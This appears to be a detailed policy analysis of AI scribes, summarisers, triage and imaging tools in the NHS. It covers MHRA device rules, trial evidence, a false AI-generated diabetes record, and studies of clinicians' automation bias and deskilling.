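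NHS England's *Adopting ambient scribing products in health and care settings* (2026) says that the national planning framework directs organisations to deploy the technology "at pace". The same page says that example hazard logs and guidance on evaluation and monitoring will follow during 2026 and 2027. Hospitals are therefore installing scribes before they have national advice on how to tell whether the scribes work safely.

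NHS England issued its rules on consent and recordings in spring 2026. Digital Health's *NHSE publishes fresh guidance on safe use of ambient scribes* (2026) reports that the Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data protection, and the National Data Guardian, who advises on the use of patients' information, gave input. The rules match much of what patients ask for. Digital Health's *NHS AI scribe rollout should include national oversight, report finds* (2026) says that participants in a public dialogue wanted clinicians to tell them about the scribe and let them opt out, particularly in sensitive consultations. But the dialogue report also called for national checks on accuracy, staff training and data security, most of which the NHS still leaves to local organisations.

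### When a scribe becomes a medical device

On 29 July 2026 the MHRA settled the question of summaries in the suppliers' favour. MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026) explains that a scribe is a medical device only if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosis or treatment. The guidance works through nine examples:

| What the product does | Medical device? |
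|---|---|
| Transcribes the consultation | No |
| Summarises it for the clinician to review | No |
| Sorts details into lists of problems or medicines for the clinician to confirm | No |
| Suggests codes that match terms used in the conversation | No |
| Drafts a letter or discharge summary from the conversation and the record | No |
| Offers "insights" that suggest diagnoses or treatments | Yes |
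| Suggests diagnoses from the conversation and test results | Yes |
| Saves the transcript and orders tests without a clinician's review | Yes |
| Only summarises, but the manufacturer claims that it guides diagnosis | Yes |

The second and last products in the table differ only in what the manufacturer says about them. That difference matters because the law defines a product's purpose by its labelling, instructions and promotional material. However, adding a disclaimer is not enough to stop a product from counting as a device. A product that offers to suggest diagnoses is a device even if the screen warns that the feature does not replace traditional methods of diagnosis.

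An occasional made-up diagnosis does not by itself bring a summarising scribe under the medical device rules, because its manufacturer did not intend it to diagnose patients. The MHRA does expect manufacturers to design their products so that such errors are rare.

In the invented consultation, the scribe wrongly suggested the code for a heart attack because someone had said the words "heart attack". Under the guidance, matching a code to a spoken term is an administrative task, so the scribe would not be regulated as a device for doing this. If it had linked the swollen ankles to the three pillows and suggested heart failure, it would have been offering a diagnosis and would be regulated as a device.

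A suggested diagnosis can mislead a doctor, who may find it hard to reject, as the clinicians in Lawton's simulations did. A gap in a summary doesn't affect the doctor's own opinion, at least during that consultation. The problem comes later, when another doctor relies on the summary to form an opinion.

The Royal College of Physicians' *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision* makes a similar objection, arguing that scribes "function as 'inference machines'" because they judge which information is important enough to include. On this view, leaving out the pillows is a clinical judgement, and a poor one, whatever the manufacturer intended. The MHRA reasons that software is not diagnostic just because it produces a useful document. It compares a scribe to software that summarises a meeting of clinical experts. The summary may be valuable to later decisions without being a diagnosis.

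The College describes the software better, since choosing what matters in a patient's story is a large part of a doctor's skill. But that doesn't mean every scribe should be regulated as a medical device. A medical secretary who writes up a clinic also has to decide what a muttered sentence meant, and the NHS has long relied on the doctor to check and sign the letter. The case for regulation depends on whether that check works as well when the draft is machine-written, fluent and without gaps.

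### How much rests on the clinician's review

In all five of the MHRA's examples of exempt products, the output goes to a clinician to review, edit or confirm. The legal test is the product's intended purpose, but these tools would be much harder to call administrative if their output went straight into the record. The product that files its own transcripts, in the eighth example, also orders tests, so the guidance leaves unclear how the MHRA would treat one that filed notes without a review and did nothing else.

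On the same day, NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a joint letter with the MHRA, told boards that users "remain responsible for reviewing, validating and approving" anything the scribe produces before anyone relies on it for patient care. It also said boards should provide training, monitor the risks (including automation bias) and make sure staff know how to report incidents.

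In its guidance, the MHRA calls warnings "the lowest level of risk reduction" and tells manufacturers to design hazards out first. An instruction to check every draft works much like a warning, because it leaves the hazard in place and relies on the user to avoid it. Manufacturers could also design scribes to link each sentence of the note to its source in the transcript, so that "Chest clear" would stand out as having no source. Scribes could also list what they had left out, although a long list would take time to read.

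The July guidance dismayed doctors and patient advocates, the BMJ reports, because they believe it relies on doctors to judge the accuracy of products they have no training to assess. This criticism is only partly fair, since a GP can spot the wrong drug in a note without technical training. But a GP can't tell from one day's notes whether a scribe omits more symptoms when the patient has a strong accent. Finding such a pattern requires monitoring across many notes, and software that reads scans needs the same kind of monitoring.

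The change in status could matter most here. Previously, suppliers had to register their scribes as Class I devices, the lowest-risk class, to join the registry. Manufacturers declare that status themselves, so the July decision did not remove an independent test of accuracy. But device manufacturers also have a legal duty to monitor their products in use, and that duty does not apply to scribes outside the device rules. The Royal College of Physicians therefore expects clinicians and trusts to bear more of the responsibility for errors.

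Hospitals can recover some of this through their contracts. The joint letter tells them to secure the right to monitor performance, audit compliance and manage changes, including updates to the supplier's AI model. A large trust with good lawyers may get those terms. In *Ambient voice technology regulation* (2026), techUK, the technology industry's trade body, welcomed the clarity of the new guidance. Suppliers of simple scribes do have fewer rules to follow.

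The distinction between simple scribes and medical devices may soon stop being useful. The joint letter asks hospitals to buy products that connect to the patient record, partly because scribes are likely to take on tasks such as ordering medicines and tests. A hospital could therefore install an exempt product and later receive an update that turns it into a medical device. Boards are supposed to have a process for noticing this, but the doctor who signs off the notes would see only a new button on the screen.

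NHS England plans to start its national support for scribes in outpatient clinics, where it hopes they will make room for more appointments. HSSIB's investigation focuses on acute hospitals and will examine how scribes have harmed or might harm patients. HSSIB expects to report in summer 2027. By then, many outpatient clinics may already have filled the time doctors need to check notes with more appointments.

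## AI that summarises records, sorts requests and advises on patients

A GP who checks an AI scribe's draft was present at the consultation, but other NHS tools work from what somebody else has written, and the person who checks their output may never have met the patient. For example, a hospital doctor may approve a summary of a stay that several colleagues managed, and a member of a GP practice's office staff may approve the summary of a hospital's letter.

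Some of these tools only condense or reorder information, while others recommend something, such as seeing a pharmacist or going without a scan.

| Use | What goes in | What comes out | Who sees it and what they can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge summary | Notes and test results from a hospital stay | A draft of part of the letter to the GP and patient | A hospital clinician, who can edit all of it |
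| Incoming letter | A letter to a GP practice | A short summary and suggested codes | Practice staff, who can correct both before filing them |
| Patient's request | The patient's answers to questions, sometimes with their medical history | Advice on which service to use, or information for the practice | The patient, who can contact the practice another way, or a clinician, who sets the priority |
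| Risk score | A heart tracing or a scan, for example | An estimate of the chance of disease | A clinician, who can order further tests anyway |

### Drafting discharge summaries

When a patient leaves hospital, a doctor writes a discharge summary telling the GP and the patient what happened and what needs to happen next. The doctor has to find this information in the electronic record, about 80% of which is free text (Carenzo, Goldsmith and colleagues, 2026, *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries*).

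Chelsea and Westminster, a London hospital trust, has used AI to draft discharge summaries since August 2025. Digital Health News' *Doctors raise safety concerns about AI discharge summary tool* (2026) reports that NHS England plans to offer the tool nationally through its Federated Data Platform, which connects data held by different NHS organisations. A large language model picks out details such as diagnoses and test results and drafts the narrative part of the summary. The doctor edits the draft and writes the sections on changes to medicines, what staff told the patient, and what to do if the patient gets worse. By the end of April 2026 a second London trust was using the tool, according to EMJ's *Health + AI Tech Show*. The tool is the first AI medical device with NHS England as its manufacturer.

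The figures on its performance come from the trust. Its staff told an advisory group in April that the tool cut the time needed by 30–40% and that audits of letters after discharge had found no safety problems. They also described a study in which the tool improved quality. The minutes, NHS England's *Transformation Check and Challenge Group* (2026), record that there were no figures yet on patients' experience and no evidence that anyone was going home earlier. The Royal College of General Practitioners, whose members receive these letters, wants an independent evaluation that includes high-pressure settings, with all the findings published.

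Researchers at Imperial College London have tested a different tool more rigorously. They took 1,294 past hospital stays and used GPT-4o mini, a small model from OpenAI, to draft summaries for about half of them. For the rest, they used the summary a clinician had written at the time. Twelve doctors judged the summaries without knowing which ones the AI had written. The approval rates below come from Imperial College London's *Could AI improve discharge summaries*, and the harm scores come from Yesil's (2026) medical news article, *AI discharge summaries outperform doctors in London trial*.

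| | AI drafts | Clinicians' summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors would approve with minor changes at most | 92% | 70% |
| Scored 3 or more for potential harm from missing or wrong information | 26.2% | 45.1% |
| Scored 3 or more for potential harm in the plan and requested actions | 26.8% | 51.5% |

The clinicians' results are poor, and they are the right standard for judging the software. But only 8% of the AI drafts were not approved, while 26% scored 3 or more for potential harm from missing or wrong information. If both percentages cover the same drafts, at least 18% were approved despite a harm score of 3 or more. A minor edit might have removed the danger, if the doctor noticed what needed editing.

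The reviewers also weren't finishing a shift, and they could compare each summary only with the written record. If nobody had written down that a patient was struggling to cope at home, neither the software nor the reviewer would have known. Half of the patients stayed three days or less, so the study is weaker evidence of how well the software handles long and complicated admissions. In the team's earlier development study, by Carenzo and colleagues, stays averaged 15 days, but the test set contained only nine cases, so the reported 78% accuracy for the plan and requested actions means seven of nine summaries.

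Doctors compared better with the software in a Dutch study, *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, which covered 292 hospital stays, each summarised once by a doctor and once by AI. The AI summaries were more concise but less complete, and the overall scores didn't differ. Both reviewers trusted 95.5% of the doctors' summaries and 85.3% of the AI's. The benefit of the software may therefore depend a good deal on how well a hospital's doctors already write summaries.

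Unlike these comparisons, *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, a small randomised trial using simulated cases, tested the arrangement that the NHS intends, in which a doctor edits the draft. Clinicians working with AI produced the best documents on average, and AI alone scored lowest on most measures. This supports the NHS position, although clinicians in a simulation don't face the time pressure of a ward. TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* reports only modest time savings in a ten-week pilot at Stanford, where 11 hospital doctors used such a tool for real patients.

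At the April meeting, a member from the National Data Guardian's office worried that doctors would check less carefully as they got used to the tool. NHS England's team plans to audit samples of letters and add controls where review times or editing habits look unsafe. Review time is useful to measure because a doctor who approves two pages in ten seconds can't have read them.

### The false diabetes record

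GP practices receive letters from hospitals. A medical summariser, a staff member who need not be a doctor, picks out what matters and adds it to the patient's record. Anima Health sells practices a tool called Annie that suggests a summary and codes for each document. The company claims in its marketing that its products can "save hours per day", but this doesn't show how often the summaries are wrong.

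*UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, 2025) describes how a healthy London man in his mid-twenties received an invitation in 2025 to diabetic eye screening, a yearly check for people with diabetes. He had never had diabetes and assumed the invitation was an administrative error. At a routine blood test the next day, the nurse asked him about the diagnosis. They looked through his record together and found summaries written by AI.

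One entry, labelled "generated by Annie AI", dated from around the time he went to hospital with severe tonsillitis. It recorded chest pain and shortness of breath, probably from angina due to coronary artery disease, and didn't mention tonsillitis. It also recorded that he had been diagnosed with type 2 diabetes late the previous year, and listed medicines with doses. The letter supposedly came from "Health Hospital" at "456 Care Road" in "Health City", with an invented postcode.

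Matthew Noble, a doctor who answered Fortune's questions for the NHS, called the mistake "a one-off case of human error". He said the practice made limited use of supervised AI. The human summariser had spotted the mistake and started to correct it, but was distracted and saved the original version. Noble described Anima as an NHS-approved system that only makes suggestions, and said a human had to review every document before the practice acted on or filed it. Anima did not respond to Fortune's questions.

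Noble's explanation is believable, but it covers only part of what went wrong. Another NHS worker told Fortune that such human errors are "fairly inevitable" if the software produces completely inaccurate summaries. If the person summarising the record had been typing from scratch, the same distraction would probably have left an unfinished entry, not an invented diabetes diagnosis.

Noble's published comments also do not make clear where the text came from. The address looks like filler from a sample letter, so Annie may have put an imaginary patient's details into the man's record rather than misread his tonsillitis letter, but this is a guess. Either way, a fairly simple automatic check could have caught the error by blocking any summary that names a hospital not mentioned in the original letter. The software could also block its first draft from being saved once somebody has begun to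 correct it.

The screening invitation presumably followed from the false diagnosis. The patient was lucky that the mistake was so implausible and that he saw a nurse the next day. Diabetes and angina would have looked ordinary in the record of a 75-year-old, and the NHS worker pointed out that many older or less literate patients might never find out about such a mistake.

Annie was registered as a Class I medical device, and Anima was seeking the stricter Class IIa. Brendan Delaney, a GP and professor of medical informatics at Imperial, argued that software acquires a medical purpose when it changes the original text, for example by summarising it. The MHRA has since taken a different view of scribes that summarise consultations for a clinician to review.

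### How a summary can decide by leaving something out

Annie left out the man's tonsillitis, but most of its errors were additions, which a reader has some chance of noticing. Suppose a woman of 58 goes into hospital with pneumonia. A CT scan confirms it and also shows a small nodule in the other lung, and the radiologist recommends another scan in three months. The AI drafts the letter to her GP: "Admitted with pneumonia. Treated with antibiotics and improved. Chest CT confirmed infection." Every sentence is true, but the letter omits the nodule and the recommended scan, so the GP won't know to arrange it.

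If the software leaves the nodule out of the letter, the effect on the patient is the same as if it had recommended no further scan. The omission is a bit harder to catch, because a doctor who read "no further scan needed" might stop and ask why. The GP may have only the letter. The hospital doctor could still find the nodule in the CT report, but a doctor who goes back to the report for every result saves little time.

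Summaries have more influence when people have to act quickly. Emergency doctors often summarise a patient in one sentence that "supports rapid decision-making" (Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues, 2026). *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments* compares AI-written and doctor-written versions of these sentences for 99 emergency visits in the United States. For example, a man with chest pain might have a history of anxiety and a previous blood clot in his lung. "Man of 45 with anxiety and chest pain" and "man of 45 with a previous lung clot and chest pain" are both accurate, but the second is much more likely to get him a scan for a new clot.

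Every summary leaves out part of the record. To find out whether the software omits important facts more often than doctors do, a hospital could take 200 past stays in which a test result needed follow-up, then count how many AI drafts and how many doctors' letters mentioned that result. This would measure dangerous omissions more directly than asking reviewers whether a summary seems complete.

Reordering is even harder to notice, because no information is missing. If a practice handles requests in the order the software suggests, the patient at the bottom of the list may not hear back until the next day.

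### Sorting patients' requests

NHS England is adding a tool to the NHS App that asks patients about their problem and adapts each question to their earlier answers. It then either directs them to a service, such as a GP, a pharmacy or A&E, or gives clinicians the information they need to prioritise patients. EIN Presswire's *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times*, a copy of NHS England's announcement, gives a target of reaching more than 200,000 patients within 12 months and all users of the App by April 2028. Patients will still be able to contact their practice in the usual ways.

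These two outputs give patients very different protection. When the tool passes information to the practice, a clinician can notice if something sounds serious. When it suggests self-care and the patient agrees, no clinician looks at the case, so this is closer to autonomous use than to support. The patient can ignore the advice, but may have used the tool because they didn't know how serious their symptoms were.

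NHS England's evidence is a trial at one Sussex practice, where 29% fewer people queued on the phone and patients were about as satisfied as before. Both figures come from NHS England. A shorter queue helps patients, but it doesn't show whether the tool sent people to the right place. Suppose a practice gets 1,000 requests a week, ten of them needing same-day attention, and the tool sends one of those ten to a pharmacy. The phone queue would be just as short, and the other 999 patients might still be satisfied.

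The University of Oxford is planning a fuller evaluation in East Sussex of a system called Intelligent Navigation. Patients also reach this one through the NHS App, and it uses their medical history as well as their symptoms. The researchers will examine whether it shortens waits for urgent care, whether it is worth the money, and whether it works for people who are uncomfortable with apps or find their symptoms hard to describe. These patients matter especially because the software depends on what people manage to tell it. The researchers should compare the system with current practice, in which a receptionist often works through a fixed list of questions. To do so, they would need to follow patients for a week or two and count how many of those sent elsewhere ended up in A&E or back with the GP.

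### Scoring a patient's risk

A risk score is closer to a recommendation than a summary is, because hospitals usually decide in advance what to do about a high or low score. Hospitals have long scored patients' risk of suddenly getting worse without AI, by adding up points for pulse, breathing rate and similar measurements. Newer software looks for patterns that nobody has written into a formula.

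Queen Mary University of London is developing one such tool, iHeF, to screen for heart failure. It analyses an ECG, a quick tracing of the heart's electrical activity, and identifies patients who don't need an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart. Another tool, from the Oxford company Optellum, estimates whether a lung nodule is cancer. Both are in NHS studies that ministers announced in June 2026 and that have not yet produced results.

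An invented example shows what the iHeF study needs to establish. Suppose 1,000 people are waiting for an echocardiogram and 200 of them have heart failure. The software gives 400 people a low score, and four of those have heart failure. Cancelling the 400 scans would shorten the queue by 40%, and 99% of those people would not have needed a scan. The four with heart failure would not be diagnosed until somebody reassessed them.

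Whether a clinician really decides depends on what the hospital does with the score. If the GP sees the score and can still request a scan, a patient with a low score but very swollen legs can have one. But if the hospital automatically rejects requests with a low score, the score alone determines whether the patient is refused a scan.

### The six pilots announced in June 2026

The government announced £8.1 million for six pilots alongside the £20 million for chest X-ray AI. The money pays for work at 12 NHS trusts and one GP partnership in England and Scotland. Clinical Services Journal's *NIHR funds six bold projects to slash NHS waiting times* describes each of them:

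| Pilot | What the technology does | Where | Main aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAMURAI-CT | Detects serious findings on head CT scans | Emergency departments in Oxford, Berkshire, Derby and Burton, and Glasgow | Cut discharge times for people with normal scans by at least 20% |
| iHeF | Screens ECGs for heart failure | Barts Health, London | Refine the tool and test it for regulatory approval |
| SWIFT LUNG | Predicts whether a lung nodule is cancer | Glasgow, the Highlands and Oxford | Speed up assessment and make care more consistent |
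| Intelligent Navigation | Sorts requests for urgent care | Wealden Ridge Partnership, East Sussex | Shorten waits and show value for money |
| SMART-XR | Reports some chest X-rays without a clinician | Oxford and Manchester | Test whether this is safe and practical |
| ORBIT | Delivers therapy online to young people with tics | Up to five NHS trusts | Gain NICE approval |

SMART-XR's researchers will compare the software's reading of a year's X-rays with clinicians' reading. The comparison takes no decisions away from clinicians, so it doesn't break Ian Murray's promise, in the same announcement, to keep them "firmly in control". It still fits awkwardly with that promise, because there would be little reason to pay for the study unless somebody was prepared to change the policy if the results were good. Oxford University Hospitals' *OUH receives national funding for major AI projects* (2026)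 calls autonomous reporting "the next frontier". Harrison-AI, the company working with the Oxford trust, is leading the study and has an obvious interest in the result.

Technologies that prove effective will spread across the NHS by "the same path as the AI X-ray tools", according to Digital Health News' *Govt pledges £20m to roll out AI X-ray tools across NHS* (2026). That precedent is discouraging, because NHS England paid for the X-ray tools in about half of England's trusts before the main trial had reported, and the trial then showed that putting flagged X-rays first had not led to earlier diagnoses. The pilots would be more useful if ministers decided now what results would stop a rollout. For SAMURAI-CT, the criteria should include the number of bleeds staff missed as well as the time patients spent in the department.

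### General chatbots

Clinicians can also ask a general chatbot to summarise a record, draft a letter or suggest a diagnosis. It is hard to tell how many do. The Royal College of General Practitioners found that just over a quarter of the GPs who answered its survey used AI at work, but this includes users of AI scribes, so it is only an upper limit on chatbot use in that group.

NHS England is now supplying a general AI assistant itself. Its *500,000 NHS staff to get new artificial intelligence tools* announced Microsoft 365 Copilot for 505,000 clinicians and support staff, with the rollout due to pass half a million people by October 2026. NHS England expects clinicians to draft letters with Copilot and ward clerks to use it to help discharge patients. Based on a trial with more than 30,000 staff at 90 organisations, it estimates that Copilot could save each person 43 minutes a day, or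 five weeks a year. For someone working normal hours, the total reaches five weeks only if they save 43 minutes every weekday of the year, including during their holidays.

Official warnings have focused on tools that staff obtain for themselves. In a June 2025 letter about scribes, NHS England warned that unapproved software could breach data protection rules. At the April 2026 meeting on the discharge tool, a member from the Information Commissioner's Office argued that clinicians using AI outside a governed NHS system posed a greater risk than the tool itself. This is a good argument for giving staff a secure tool, since a doctor in a hurry may otherwise paste a patient's notes into a public website.

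A secure tool can still produce an incomplete summary. The British Medical Association's representative at the same meeting doubted that generic language models were suitable for producing discharge letters, even with a doctor checking them. Chelsea and Westminster replied that clinicians had led the design and testing of its tool, which shows doctors the standards for each section as they edit, and that staff audit the letters afterwards. A doctor who asks Copilot to condense a patient's notes gives a similar model much the same task without those safeguards.

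## Whether clinicians catch the AI's mistakes

The safeguards on the discharge summary tool, like most NHS arrangements for using AI, depend on a clinician noticing when the software is wrong. Researchers have tested this by deliberately giving clinicians wrong advice and by comparing their findings with and without AI. Many clinicians, including some with long experience, followed the wrong advice. Yet in the largest trial of routine breast screening, radiologists using AI missed fewer cancers overall. Both can be true because a radiologist can do worse on the few cases the software gets wrong and better on the rest.

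### Trusting the software too much or too little

Besides showing automation bias, clinicians can make the opposite mistake and reject correct AI advice. *Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, calls this algorithmic aversion.

False alarms probably make readers more likely to dismiss correct flags. In the invented example of 10,000 chest X-rays, only 85 of the 1,075 flags pointed to a cancer, so a reader who dismissed every flag without looking would be right about 92% of them. A reader who has just dismissed eleven false flags has good reason to expect the twelfth to be false too. In LungIMPACT, where the software and the reader disagreed, reviewers judged more than four nodule flags wrong for every one they judged right.

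*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on clinicians who use AI, describes a more extreme case from the United States. Hundreds of hospitals installed software that warned staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone independent had evaluated it. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, about 88% of its alerts were false and it had missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases. The researchers didn't study how staff responded, so the figures don't show how many correct alerts people ignored. But staff would have had to respond to about eight alerts to reach one patient with sepsis.

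Raising the threshold for a flag would reduce false alarms, but the software would also miss more, and a reader who relies on it would have to catch those misses.

### A formula for the miss rate

Let *s* be the AI's sensitivity, *a* the share of flagged cancers that the reader misses, and *b* the share of unflagged cancers that the reader misses. The share of all cancers that the reader misses when using the AI is then:

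M = s·a + (1 − s)·b

Suppose 1,000 patients have cancer and the AI flags 900 of them (*s* = 0.9). The reader wrongly dismisses 5% of those flags, which is 45 cancers. Of the 100 unflagged cancers, the reader misses half, or 50. The total missed is 95, so M is 9.5%. If the same reader working alone would have missed 20%, or 200 cancers, using the AI has cut the misses by more than half.

If unflagged cancers are no harder to see than the rest, the reader working alone would have missed 20 of the 100 cancers the AI didn't flag, but misses 50 when using the AI. The software has therefore helped 135 patients whose cancers it flagged and harmed 30 whose cancers it didn't.

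Changing one number at a time shows what the total depends on most:

| Invented situation | *s* | *a* | *b* | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 90% | 5% | 50% | 9.5% |
| The reader finds none of the unflagged cancers | 90% | 5% | 100% | 14.5% |
| The reader dismisses many more correct flags | 90% | 20% | 50% | 23% |
| The software gets much worse and nobody notices | 60% | 5% | 50% | 23% |

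If the software was this good, a reader who found none of the unflagged cancers would still do better overall than one working alone. At a sensitivity of 90%, raising *a* by one percentage point adds nine times as many missed cancers as raising *b* by one point. Readers tired of false alarms could therefore miss more cancers in total than readers who trust the software too much. The patients in the second row might still feel badly treated, since an unaided radiologist would have found most of their cancers.

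### Wrong advice on scans

The best-known experiment dates from 2023. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a rating that supposedly came from a new AI system but that the researchers had chosen. The first ten ratings were all correct, to build up trust. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong. Sánchez gives the results:

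| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the advice was right | Rated correctly when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got more than half the cases wrong when the advice was wrong. The table compares results with right and wrong advice and has no baseline without advice, so some of the gap comes from the help radiologists got from correct ratings.

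A similar problem affects *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a breast-imaging simulation with trainees. Its researchers counted any answer that matched the AI's wrong suggestion as automation bias, but some trainees might have made the same mistake without the AI.

An eye-tracking study with NHS staff did include unaided reading. Ten breast-screening readers interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. In the formula, *b* rose from 29% to 61%, which is worse than in the invented example. This result is the most relevant to the NHS because the readers were NHS staff and the AI's error was a missing flag. However, there were only ten readers, and the researchers deliberately included an unusually high number of AI errors.

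*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a 2025 experiment on brain scans, found that more experienced readers were less swayed by wrong AI advice. Nine readers each checked 20 scans for aneurysms (bulges in a blood vessel), once with AI marks and once without. Some marks pointed to harmless features. Inexperienced readers rated those scans "unremarkable" in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. For moderately experienced readers the number fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19.

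The difference may arise because a mark on a blood vessel is easy to check. An expert can look at the marked spot and recognise a normal variation, whereas a rating for a whole mammogram doesn't show the reader where to look. Sánchez suggests a similar explanation for AI advice in general but notes that nobody has tested it directly.

In another experiment that Sánchez cites, the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether they believed it came from an AI or a human expert. But a colleague's mistake usually affects one department, while a fault in a widely used AI product can mislead clinicians in dozens of hospitals at once.

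### Faster reading without better accuracy

EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading Without Improving Accuracy* describes a study by researchers at the Technical University of Munich, in which five radiologists with one to six years' experience read X-rays from 1,200 consecutive patients. They read them once without AI and once with each of four commercial products, at least two weeks apart.

None of the products consistently improved accuracy. Some radiologists became less accurate with some products when looking for nodules or fluid around the lungs, because they reported more findings that weren't there. Three of the five radiologists read faster, by a median of 6 to 17 seconds per case. That would save 16 to 45 hours a year for a radiographer who reports 9,500 chest X-rays a year, as at the Royal Surrey.

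Four of the five radiologists also felt more confident, and some asked for a senior opinion less often. This saves time if they are right, but if they are more confident but no more accurate, the patient loses a human check without any benefit.

The result may slightly understate the software's accuracy. The researchers judged accuracy mainly against the hospital's original report, and also used CT results for patients who had them. If the original radiologist overlooked a nodule and the patient had no CT, a correct flag would have counted as a false alarm.

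An older study of NHS X-rays was more favourable. *Enhancing Early Lung Cancer Detection on Chest Radiographs with AI-assistance* (Dissez, Tay and colleagues, 2022) tested a product from the British company Behold.ai with 11 readers (radiologists, trainees and reporting radiographers). With the AI, their average sensitivity for lung cancer rose from 66% to 77%. Specificity fell from 81% to 75%, but that change could be due to chance. Seven authors worked for the company, and others held shares or options in it. Every reader used the AI in the second session, so practice may explain some of the gain.

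The NHS test set also contained far more disease than a normal list, with confirmed lung cancer in 72 of its 400 patients. Readers using the software became slightly worse at detecting several abnormalities that it was not designed to flag. Those changes were not statistically significant, but a department should watch for them because a chest X-ray report has to cover more than cancer.

### Wrong advice from a language model

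Advice in fluent text may be harder to check than a mark on a scan, because the doctor has to redo much of the reasoning to see whether the conclusion is right. In one randomised trial, 44 doctors worked through six written cases and could consult a language model. Half were offered the model's unaltered suggestions, and the other half were offered suggestions with serious errors deliberately inserted in three of the cases. The second group reasoned less accurately, even though all 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training in using AI.

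Doctors may also fail to benefit from good advice. Another randomised trial gave 50 doctors difficult written cases and let half of the doctors use GPT-4, which OpenAI has since replaced. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, no clear difference. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the doctors who used it either asked poor questions or didn't accept enough of its answers. The researchers suggested that doctors had dismissed correct ideas that contradicted their first impression, but did not measure this.

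Both trials used written cases, so the doctors could not examine a patient or order another test. But even in practice, noticing an error does not always mean it gets corrected. A staff member spotted the mistake in the false diabetes record but then saved the wrong version.

### Whether clinicians lose their skills

Clinicians who rely on AI may gradually become worse at doing the task without it, a problem known as deskilling. Most of the direct evidence comes from a single study of colonoscopy in Poland, published in 2025.

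During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The quality of the examination is judged partly by the detection rate, the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four centres that introduced AI to highlight possible growths. They compared only colonoscopies done without AI, from the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 patients) to 22.4% (145 of 648). At the earlier rate, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 39 more patients in the later period.

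The study's before-and-after design leaves room for other explanations. Sánchez notes that the patients may have differed between the two periods, and that seasonal changes or a longer trend could have contributed. The researchers still found lower detection after the AI arrived when they adjusted for other differences, but they could adjust only for recorded differences. Comparing these centres with similar ones that had no AI would have given stronger evidence. The study also can't show whether the doctors had lost skill or were making less effort on the days without AI. This matters because effort should return quickly if the software disappears, while lost skill might need retraining.

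The fall matters less if doctors nearly always have the AI. In a trial of 685 patients, adenoma detection rose by 14.4 percentage points with AI, from 40.4% to 54.8%. Based on the two studies, this gain would outweigh the fall if a hospital used AI in more than about 30% of colonoscopies. With the smaller gain of 8.8 points from another trial, the figure is about 40%. These estimates are very rough because the hospitals had different starting rates and most of the extra adenomas were small.

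But doctors have to work without AI when the software fails, the supplier goes bankrupt, or they move to a hospital that hasn't bought it. Skill also matters while the software is running. If radiologists became worse at finding cancers unaided, they would miss more of the ones the AI didn't flag, and *b* would rise.

Researchers could look for this in the SAMURAI-Fracture trial, because each site switches its AI software on and off in alternate months. At sites that start with it off, they could compare the fractures staff missed in the first month with those missed in later months without AI.

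### Reading the scan before seeing the AI

A reader who looks at the scan before the AI's output can't be falsely reassured by a missing flag until they have formed an opinion. Dissez and colleagues told their readers to look at the scan first, and reported that in only 15 of 4,400 readings, the reader failed to report a suspected cancer because the AI hadn't flagged it.

That is 0.3%, but most of those readings were of people without lung cancer, in whom this mistake was impossible. Only 792 were of the 72 patients who had it, and the software will have flagged most of those patients. The study had no group that saw the AI first, so it can't show whether the order made a difference. EDITH should provide some evidence on this. The specialist reads before the AI in one arm and sees the AI's rating first in another, although the arms also differ in other ways.

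Reading a scan before seeing the AI's output could also make a radiologist more likely to dismiss a correct flag, for example if they have already decided that the flagged shadow is an old scar.

The Royal College of Radiologists published new guidance on using AI in radiology reporting in October 2026, replacing its 2021 edition, according to a hospital library's digest (TRFT Library and Knowledge Service, 2026). The consultation draft, *Integrating image analysis artificial intelligence with radiology reporting workflows (RIS and PACS)*, says trainees should interpret a scan before they see any AI analysis. It recommends showing the AI's marks as a layer that the hospital can hide during the first reading and reveal afterwards. It warns against software that returns a copy of the image with permanent marks, because a trainee cannot "unsee" them, yet an appendix says this format is "currently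 acceptable".

The draft has no similar rule for consultants. It requires the AI analysis to be ready before a human starts to interpret the scan, so an experienced radiologist can easily look at the AI's marks first. The mammography experiment suggests that exempting consultants is a mistake, since very experienced radiologists also followed wrong advice. A hospital could have the analysis ready but hide it from all radiologists until they have read the scan themselves.

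Hiding the marks may not be enough, because under the draft the worklist would also show the abnormalities the AI found, such as "lung nodule", so that radiologists can sort scans by them. A radiologist who sorts the list this way knows what the AI found before opening the image. Reading the whole scan before looking at the AI's results also probably takes longer than checking the marked spots, which could conflict with the draft's first standard, that AI should not add to radiologists' burden. If the time saved in Munich came from letting the software guide the search, a hospital that required radiologists to read first might lose that saving.

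### Warnings, training and time

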